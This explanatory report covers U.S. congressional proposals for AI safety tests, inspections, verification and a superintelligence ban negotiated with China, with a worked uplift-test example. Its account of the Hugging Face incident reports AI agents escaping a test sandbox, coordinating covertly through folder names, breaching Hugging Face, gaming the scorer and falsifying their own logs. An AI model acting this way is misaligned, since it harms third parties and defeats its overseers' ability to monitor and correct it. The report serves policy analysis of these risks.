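# Proposals for a U.S.-China agreement on AI inspections and safety standards

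## Background: the technology, the dangers and the forms an agreement can take

In September 2026 members of the United States Congress asked President Donald Trump to negotiate with China over the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to him shortly before a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Passages of their letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* call for talks on testing standards, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems and technical means of enforcement. The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* reported that Representative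 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. The two governments have since opened a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. As of early December 2026 no binding agreement required either country to test, open up or limit its models.

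The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. The two statements in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the White House's "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is the same body as China's "AI Dialogue". The dialogue has no special connection with the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

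A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Developers train a very large neural network on text, code and images, then train it further on tasks where it earns a reward for success. This takes thousands of specialised chips and an enormous amount of computation, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. A company can keep the weights to itself and sell access to the model, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing them, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Companies increasingly run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions.

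The main U.S. developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the most advanced so far. Khanna wrote to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, asking each to commit to a binding agreement with the American laboratories.

China is behind the United States, though how far depends on what one measures. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times in September that the country appeared to be falling behind its American competitors. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building a domestic supply of chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. American export controls, which restrict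 sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, leave Nvidia's second-tier H200 as the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence.

China can be years behind in chips without being years behind in models. Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad, which Washington moved to restrict further in November, and they can copy existing models. U.S. officials say they have found Chinese-linked entities trying to steal or replicate leading American models. One way to replicate a model is distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. OpenAI expects other developers, including open-weight ones, to match the capabilities of its mid-2026 models soon. The company has an interest in making the issue seem urgent, but its forecast suggests that a lead in models may be short.

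### The dangers the proposals name

The proposals aim to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance of very large harm such as mass casualties, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. A capable system that pursues a badly specified goal and gets around whatever obstructs it would be enough to cause this, even without malice or consciousness. The concern extends to China, where, Chan notes, Xi named technological loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July.

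Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human work, would make that danger more acute. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to use their best models in training the next ones, which partly automates this process. Many researchers expect that the first company to automate it fully could gain a lead that nobody else can close. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that advised Sanders on his bill, calls recursive self-improvement "the most likely candidate for the point of no return". He argues that people cannot control even the AI that exists now, and that it keeps getting more powerful.

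Biological and chemical weapons are part of the debate because of "uplift", researchers' term for the extra ability a model gives someone without expert training. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer follow-up questions, find the error in a failed procedure and adapt a plan to the equipment at hand. The fear is that this help would increase the small number of people able to make a pathogen or a nerve agent. This could happen even if the AI stays under human control, because the user supplies the intention.

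A criminal or a government can use an AI model to launch a large cyberattack on a hospital network or a power grid. A model can also launch one against a computer system that nobody told it to attack, though this was largely hypothetical until the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company while taking a test.

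The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent must exploit the weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with no intended access to the internet or to other agents. The agents did share one internal service, a store of software packages.

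Agents had been misusing that store for weeks. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the first note appeared there on 12 May, when an agent in a training run wrote a file asking other agents for missing data. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and in late June they gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI's security staff traced some of this activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and judged that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the store down. Staff closed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but their leaders had not grasped what the agents' message-passing meant.

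A day later, agents rebuilt the message board by writing their messages into folder names. The fullest count comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They collected login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, combined them with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, ran code on 41 of its production server workers and copied four private code repositories.

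Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its network on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, which conflicts with OpenAI's chronology. In both accounts, OpenAI's agents had been loose for more than a week before the company knew.

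No human directed the attack, and METR concluded that the agents targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Some were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited. The agents had worked out how to compute the flags without doing the tasks, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag as well. It made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the logs of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

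These findings have limits. The outside team spent six days on OpenAI's premises, worked within dates that OpenAI set and relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. It gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information, but says that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from cases the report flags. The team did not examine how OpenAI had responded.

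The incident moved the debate because a danger that had been hypothetical had now happened, to a known victim. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the outside investigators added, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last such warning. The seventeen senators cited "safety incidents" as a reason to negotiate, and Chan says that Beijing is watching such cases closely. The incident still fell short of the loss of control that the proposals are meant to prevent, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them and had tested them without the safeguards it applies to its products. But the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule that took effect only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered it.

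### Standards, audits, inspections and verification

Proposals often fail to distinguish between four terms. The first, a safety standard, is an agreed requirement for how a developer must test, secure or monitor a model and what result is acceptable, whether or not anyone checks compliance. For example, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national technical committee on cybersecurity, lists self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments among the risks, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. The framework is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

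In an audit, outsiders review a developer's records or practices against agreed questions, usually at the developer's invitation. The METR and Redwood investigation was close to an audit, since OpenAI asked for it, chose its scope and opened its files. In an inspection, someone independent of the developer examines a laboratory, data centre or model, or its records. For the purposes of a treaty, the inspector also has a right to enter. China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services give its regulators such a power at home, allowing them to inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI to the public. Zhao contrasts this power with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place an outside evaluator inside the laboratory with an employee's access while training is under way. Neither U.S. nor Chinese law requires such a placement today.

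Verification is any means by which one party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. The New START nuclear treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to conduct up to 18 on-site inspections of the other's forces a year, alongside data exchanges and satellite observation. Domestic inspection alone is not enough for verification, because even if a Chinese regulator knew exactly what a Chinese laboratory was training, the United States would learn only what China chose to share.

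### Legal forms an agreement could take

An American president can make an international commitment in four main ways, which differ in who must consent and what the commitment binds.

Under the U.S. Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 attend). A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both chambers, which can authorise it by statute before the president signs or approve it afterwards, although a filibuster can raise the Senate's threshold to 60 votes. The United States has made most of its modern trade agreements this way. A sole executive agreement, such as the 1981 Algiers Accords that ended the Iran hostage crisis, rests on the president's own constitutional powers and requires no vote. All three bind the United States under international law.

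In a political commitment, leaders state what they intend to do. A leader who breaks the promise loses credibility and may face retaliation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and Trump left it in 2018 without asking Congress. In Shenzhen in November 2026, he and Xi reached an even looser understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

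The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty obligation that binds the United States internationally does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Because the frontier laboratories are private companies, a promise to admit foreign inspectors would very probably need an act of Congress behind it, whatever form the promise took. A sole executive agreement would have the least domestic force, because a president generally cannot use one to override existing statutes. Even a binding agreement may not last, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress, as Trump did in 2019 from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

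### What Congress can make a president do

Congress cannot make a president negotiate. The Supreme Court wrote in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that the president "alone negotiates". Scholars have long criticised the breadth of that opinion, but the Court repeated the point about treaty negotiation in 2015. Lawmakers sometimes pass statutes that tell a president to seek an agreement, but presidents tend to treat them as advice, and there is no practical way to compel a signature.

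Congress can influence an agreement in several ways. It can set negotiating objectives and promise a quick vote on a deal that meets them, as it has done for trade. It can fund the technical work that verification needs, hold hearings and require reports. The Case-Zablocki Act already obliges the executive branch to send Congress the text of binding agreements and, since 2023, of some important non-binding ones. Congress can also regulate American laboratories directly, which would give a president a domestic inspection system to offer in exchange for a Chinese one.

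Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reported the result of the November midterm elections and Trump's vow to veto Democratic legislation. The National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) gives the party at least 54 senators, counting the independents who sit with it, and probably more than 250 of the 435 members of the House. These majorities are enough to pass a resolution in either chamber or to issue subpoenas. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. Two Senate races were still undecided when *2026 Midterm Election* appeared, so Democrats would need between 11 and 13 Republican senators to override a veto or approve a treaty.

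## The case for shared safety tests and inspections

Members of Congress who want common safety tests with China made their case in two letters, a bill and a policy framework between 18 September and 7 October 2026. They agree that the worst risks of frontier models cross borders and that the United States should deal directly with China on those risks, but they disagree about how much to ask of China. Most of them have thought more about safety standards than about who would enter laboratories to check compliance.

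### The two letters

Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote on 18 September to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they asked the administration to pursue four aims:

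- shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety, meaning limits that neither country would let a developer cross
- a standing crisis channel, which the two governments would also use to report anomalous events
- measures against the spread of advanced AI capability to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety

They point out that people in one country can misuse a model that a company trained in another, and that the result could be a deadly pathogen or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They argue that the United States and China are vulnerable to the same risks, yet had "no reliable means to inform one another" of them. They wanted the dialogue to be "focused and practical" and to deal with dangers that neither country can manage alone. None of the four aims requires a binding agreement or gives outsiders a right to examine a laboratory. Each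 government could adopt the shared standards at home and enforce them as it saw fit.

The senators who wrote to Trump on 23 September wanted considerably more. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, and 16 colleagues signed it, including Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Maria Cantwell. They asked Trump to raise AI personally with Xi instead of leaving it to lower-level officials, and to seek a formal agreement on how developers build, test and use frontier models. In the passages published by the Senate Commerce Committee, they asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", so that neither side has to rely on the other's declarations.

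Accounts of the letter differ on how firmly the senators want AI development to slow down. IANS reported that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. Politico reported the letter first, and enikos.gr's Greek summary of that report describes a stronger request, for a formal agreement that would slow the development of the most advanced systems and possibly pause it. A slowdown or pause would apply to frontier models, not to most uses of AI.

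The senators were also worried about weapons. Both countries are building AI into their armed forces, including autonomous and unmanned systems, and the senators want people to keep meaningful control over its use. Laboratory tests would do little to ensure this, because a model could pass every safety test before release and still end up in a weapon that fires without a human decision. The rule would have to cover how armed forces use AI as well as what the model can do.

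According to IANS, the senators consider the safeguards in both countries inadequate. American developers submit their models for testing before release under a voluntary scheme. China reportedly requires testing and registration for some applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applies the rules. They did not want Congress to wait for Beijing, and said that lawmakers and companies should keep working on domestic safeguards while the governments talk.

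They chose China as the first partner because they expect other countries to follow. They wrote that any guardrails the two countries develop "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide". Cooperation with many other countries would come later.

### The Liccardo-Kiley bill

Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, both of California, offered the most detailed plan. They announced in a 22 September release, carried by Targeted News Service, that they would introduce the bill. Liccardo called it bipartisan, which is true in a narrow sense because he is a Democrat and Kiley is an independent. But the bill would probably need Republican votes to survive a veto, and neither sponsor is a Republican.

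The bill would first remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. Export control law is one likely barrier, because it can treat disclosing controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export. An engineer explaining how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities may not know in advance which details are controlled, so a cautious employer would keep the engineer out of the discussions. Liccardo wants them to start early because, he said, "a lot of technical work must begin now" before political leaders can usefully negotiate.

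The bill would still prohibit participants from sharing proprietary intellectual property, sensitive cybersecurity and national security information, and anything that could help someone distil an American model. It would also instruct the Commerce Department to pursue protections against distillation. These provisions respond to the objection that safety talks would reveal American laboratories' work to China. They also make the talks harder, since a detailed account of how a model fails a test can reveal a lot about how it works.

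The negotiating mandate goes to the State Department and other parts of the administration. IANS reported that it covers model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification of compliance, and that the sponsors want the resulting safeguards to be binding. The negotiators would concentrate on three groups of risks:

- loss of human control, and failures to keep AI systems aligned with their intended purposes
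- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes easier to carry out
- major cybersecurity dangers

This list leaves out most of what governments regulate in AI, such as privacy, bias, copyright and employment. A short list makes agreement easier, because China and the United States would not have to reconcile their very different rules on speech and personal data.

Independent audits may be the part of the mandate with the widest support in the United States. Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But support for an American auditor does not imply support for a Chinese one, and the companies have much more to lose from a foreign auditor.

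The incident-reporting provision would collect accounts of failures over time so that experts on both sides can learn from them. The hotline would be for emergencies in progress, such as when one government sees a cyberattack coming from the other's territory and needs to know whether a person ordered it. Liccardo hopes that establishing red lines now will make the hotline less necessary later.

The bill would authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. CAISI would bring together experts from industry, universities and civil society to write common standards for testing, evaluation and verification. The Biden administration founded it as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. FedScoop reported that Congress had never authorised the body, so an administration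 that lost interest could close it or rename it again. A separate draft bill would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it; an appropriations bill has to provide the funds. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026), a House spending draft from the spring would fund work leading to "verification approaches for potential international agreements". For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's spending act gave $10 million to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far they trail American ones. Liccardo and Kiley would authorise ten times that amount.

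Finally, the State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month. This is a demanding schedule for diplomacy, in which months can pass without a meeting, but it would make it hard for an administration to let the talks lapse quietly.

The mandate is the weakest part of the bill because Congress cannot force a president to negotiate. The legal protection for experts, the work on standards and the reports to Congress could go ahead even under a president with no interest in a deal. A later president would then have a set of tests and a group of specialists who had already met their Chinese counterparts.

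The bill's immediate prospects are poor. Eleven other AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new House may be more receptive. Ted Lieu, who signed the Meeks letter, joins the Democratic leadership in January and is drafting his own bill on AI testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

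### Cantwell's framework

Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, signed the Van Hollen letter and two weeks later published a six-point framework that relies much more on domestic law. NIST would write measurable safety requirements for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and systems that operate beyond human control. Independent auditors would check a model against those requirements before release. Government and outside experts would keep testing it afterwards, including for the ability to modify itself in ways that get around safety controls or human oversight. The framework would also protect employees who report safety problems from retaliation and make companies legally accountable for foreseeable harm.

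Cantwell would develop common standards with allies but asks China only for a secure crisis channel, modelled on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow. IANS reported that the two governments would use it after a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another incident that threatened either country's security. The governments have since agreed to create such a channel, so her China policy is closer to being met than anyone else's.

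She would also coordinate export controls with other countries to keep the most advanced American technology away from adversaries. Her party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips the same week the Van Hollen letter went out. Supporters of shared tests see no contradiction, because a government can deny a rival the best hardware and still want the rival's models to be safe. Beijing may disagree. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Chinese delegation to the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, came mainly to get export controls lifted, while the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Washington should still refuse to trade chips for safety commitments.

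| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would inspect | Whether it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeks-Bera-Jacobs letter | Conduct beyond agreed red lines; the spread of advanced capability to third parties | Nobody from outside; the governments would exchange warnings | No; it seeks a sustained dialogue |
| Van Hollen letter | Development, testing and use of frontier models, possibly including a mutual pause | Unspecified; it seeks technical means of checking compliance | Yes, if the governments reach a formal agreement |
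| Liccardo-Kiley bill | Loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; major cyber dangers | Independent auditors, on terms that negotiators would settle | The safeguards would bind both countries, but Congress cannot compel a deal |
| Cantwell framework | Release of American models that fail federal safety standards | Independent auditors and government testers in the United States | It would bind American developers if enacted; China would join only a crisis channel |

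Inspection is the least developed part of these plans. Liccardo and Kiley come closest with independent audits and verification, but each country could satisfy that wording by using its own auditors at home. Representative Khanna asks for "basic inspections" together with a ban on some kinds of AI.

### The argument

The supporters' reasons fit together roughly as follows:

1. Frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and a sufficiently capable system could escape human control.
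2. A model built in one country can do this harm in another.
3. Neither the United States nor China has adequate safeguards today.
4. However well one country regulates its own developers, it therefore remains exposed to the other's models.
5. Each government thus has a selfish reason to want the other's models tested, and can offer tests of its own in return.
6. Neither government can take the other's word for the results, so the tests need independent checks.

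Proponents conclude that the U.S. and Chinese governments should negotiate common tests with a means of verification, and that the technical work should begin before an agreement is politically possible.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first premise with good evidence that AI agents can carry out a serious cyberattack that nobody ordered. It is much weaker evidence about pathogens, for which the letter describes only what models could be used to do. The second premise is hard to dispute for any model that people can download or reach over the internet. Singer writes that a model can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen, and he expects Chinese models to soon match the cyber abilities of the best American models of spring 2026.

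The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Two governments can fear the same danger and still respond differently, and one may decide that staying ahead is safest. Liccardo's reply is that "no human wins a race to superintelligence that exceeds human control". This is persuasive about loss of control, because the first country to build an uncontrollable system would suffer along with everyone else. It is also fairly persuasive about terrorists' use of biological weapons, since an epidemic would spread across borders. It is less convincing about cyberattacks. Both governments run offensive cyber operations, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to them as well as frightening. In a shared cyber test, each side would therefore be telling its rival about an ability it might want to keep.

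"We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them," Liccardo said, comparing the situation to the Cold War, when American lives depended on talking to the Soviet Union. If the United States trusted China, a Chinese report that a model had passed its tests might be enough. Without that trust, somebody has to be able to detect a false report. The senators put verification at the centre of their proposal for the same reason.

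Competition is another reason for common rules. Thorough testing takes time, and a company that waits for results may fall behind one that does not. If developers in both countries had to run the same tests at the same stage, no company would fall behind by being careful. This benefit disappears if one side can secretly skip the tests, because only the honest side would then be delayed.

### How a shared test could work

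Liccardo leaves the design of the tests to technical experts, who would have to produce what he calls "shared safety metrics" and "standardized testing". One good example is a test of whether an AI system will help someone make biological weapons, because both countries have reason to fear such help and the test itself could spread dangerous knowledge. The sketch below uses invented numbers to show how a shared test could work.

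#### The threat and the tasks

The governments would first agree on whom they are worried about. If they chose a person with some university biology, an internet connection and no laboratory experience, the test would have to measure how much the model helps that person beyond what search engines and textbooks already provide. A trained virologist would be a different case, because the virologist needs less help and a model would have to offer far more expertise to be useful.

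Testers could start with a cheap screening test. Specialists would write questions about planning and troubleshooting procedures, and grade the model's answers against those of experts. Only a model that did well would go on to a trial with human volunteers, who would attempt laboratory tasks that require similar skills but use harmless organisms. Half the volunteers would have only the internet, and the other half would also have the model.

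Both stages should use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions. Otherwise the testers would learn only that the model refused those questions on that day. They would then test the version with safeguards separately, using a "red team" of people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. The questions would have to stay secret, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to fail those specific questions. The tasks would also have to exist in both English and Chinese for the comparison to be fair.

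#### The threshold

If *p*<sub>m</sub> is the share of volunteers who succeed with the model and *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share who succeed without it, the uplift is

*U* = *p*<sub>m</sub> − *p*<sub>c</sub>

Suppose the governments agree that an uplift of 10 percentage points is too much. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 25 succeed with the model and 10 without it, so the measured uplift is 15 points. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points, so the true uplift could be below the limit even though the measured uplift is above it.

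The agreement must settle in advance how to treat such a result. This model would fail under a cautious rule, which requires the whole interval to lie below 10 points, but pass under a permissive rule, which fails a model only if the whole interval lies above 10 points. Two governments could agree on the same threshold and still reach opposite verdicts if they hadn't agreed on which rule to apply. Larger trials would narrow the interval, but testers would need about 430 people in each group to get it to 5 points either way. Few developers would accept that delay for every model, which is why the screening test matters.

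#### Who runs it, and when

The easiest arrangement politically would be for each country to test its own developers' models under a common protocol. CAISI could run the tests in the United States or license others to run them, and Beijing would name its own testers. The draft AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

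Each side would then need some assurance that the other's secret questions were as hard as its own. Both could run their tests on the same open-weight models and compare the scores. If the Chinese test found little danger in a model that the American test rated highly dangerous, the experts would know that the two tests did not measure the same thing. Some evidence suggests that the two countries' tests could converge. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the lab's results as similar to his company's.

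Comparing scores on public models would show that the Chinese testers had a good test, but not that they had used it honestly on an unreleased Chinese model. That would require an American observer at the test, or technical proof from the testers of which model they had examined. The shared standard would then become an inspection, and both governments would have to give foreigners access to their most valuable software.

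The timing of the test matters as much as who runs it. Cantwell would require audits before release, but these would miss an internal model like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack, even though an employee or a thief could misuse it. The senators' formula is better here because it includes development. One test is not enough because, as Singer points out, models, unlike cars, change after they go on sale. Developers update them and users discover new abilities, so the protocol would also have to specify which changes require a new test.

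#### What each side discloses

The two governments would exchange only what is needed to make the results meaningful. Each could report which model it tested, which version of the protocol it used, whether the model passed, and how uncertain the result was. Singer would bar them from sharing how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into a model. The Liccardo-Kiley bill would also bar sharing trade secrets and anything useful for distillation. Singer also wants the U.S. government to work closely with developers, who know best which details would reveal sensitive information, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests.

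Even a report that gives only a "fail" would reveal to the other government, and to anyone else who obtains it, that a particular company has a model that can help people make biological weapons. That would make the model more attractive to steal, so a disclosure rule would need to come with a rule on how developers protect the weights of a model that has failed.

#### What follows a failure

A company that sells access to its model could delay the release, add safeguards and submit the model again. The red team would try to bypass the safeguards, and if the remaining uplift was below the threshold, the company could release the model. The protocol could also allow the company to offer the full model to a small number of approved researchers.

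Adding safeguards such as refusals does not fix an open-weight model that fails a safety test, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. The model therefore has to be tested without safeguards, and if it fails, the only effective response is not to release the weights. This would affect China more, because many of its leading developers release their weights. Negotiators would have to decide whether applying the same test and threshold to both countries imposes an equal obligation.

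Domestic law would have to supply the penalties. Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, a developer that fails to report a hazard found by auditors would pay $1 million per violation. Lieu's harsher AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. For a system that earned $500 million, the $1 million penalty would equal 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and 25 days of maximum penalties under Lieu's bill would equal the full year's revenue.

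However, Lieu's bill would not cover this example, in which a model fails its biological test before release. The bill applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. An agreement with China would need both countries to have laws that let a regulator act on a test result before anyone is harmed. A government that then ignored a failed test by one of its own companies could not be fined, but the other government could protest, publish the result or stop complying with the agreement.

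## The case for a treaty that bans or pauses some AI development

Some legislators think the United States and China should forbid the most dangerous AI systems, not just test them. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, and Sanders wants a treaty to ban it in both countries. Khanna wants a treaty against recursive self-improvement. All three also want tests or monitoring. Their hardest problem is defining exactly what a treaty would forbid, because AI already does much of the work of building new AI.

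### Why a failed test may come too late

Testers can measure a model's abilities only after a company has built it. That is early enough for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the model does nothing until a user asks and the company can withhold it from users. It may be too late for a model that might act against the people testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some agents falsified the logs of their own actions. A more capable system might hide its abilities until testing ended. If so, the safest time to stop it would be before training.

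The speed of AI development is another reason for a ban or pause. Kokotajlo (2026) used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that AI companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. He told a Senate subcommittee that people in such a company would resemble a board of directors, relying on the AIs to explain work that kept getting faster. A visiting inspector would probably have to rely on the same explanations. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, argues that efforts to keep AI under control lack time rather than chips, energy or money, and that the U.S. and Chinese governments could help provide that time.

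Supporters also doubt that a company would act on a bad result. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outruns their safeguards. But each company decides whether it has reached that point, and stopping could let competitors overtake it. A legal ban would take that decision away from the company.

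These arguments are strongest for systems that might escape human control. They give much less reason to halt a model whose main danger is malicious use, since the company can restrict who uses it. A ban on systems above a certain level of ability would still require tests to measure that ability.

### How Sanders came to want a treaty

In March 2026, before he asked for anything from China, Sanders introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026).

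He made more modest requests of the two governments in May, before Trump's trip to Beijing. He proposed that they share technical information, set safety standards for models and consider red lines, MeriTalk reported. He had also already raised the possibility of restricting superintelligent systems that people could not control.

By September it had become his main demand. According to Common Dreams, on 13 September he called on Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and compared it with the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. In May he had proposed more limited cooperation, which would have let both countries keep building more powerful models under agreed rules.

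Sanders justified the bill he announced that month by pointing to incidents from the summer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all hacked into other organisations' systems, and researchers had made new viruses with AI. Some of these incidents support his case better than others. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, whereas Meta's model could reach the internet because of a mistake in setting up a test. Better testing procedures might have prevented Meta's incident without a ban. The viruses show that AI can help with biological design, but a new virus may not be able to infect people, let alone cause a pandemic.

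### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which news reports call the Sanders-Casar bill, on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

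The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this covers models already on sale, which match people at many kinds of writing, coding and examination questions. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower and requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A company might have to destroy a product under the broader wording that it could keep under the narrower one. A court would apply the bill's own text, not either summary.

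Under both versions, a system would also be illegal if it could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the U.S. government, regardless of how its abilities compare with people's. This test is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but it is even harder to measure. Because testers cannot try this directly, they would have to test simpler abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and estimate what the model could achieve by combining them.

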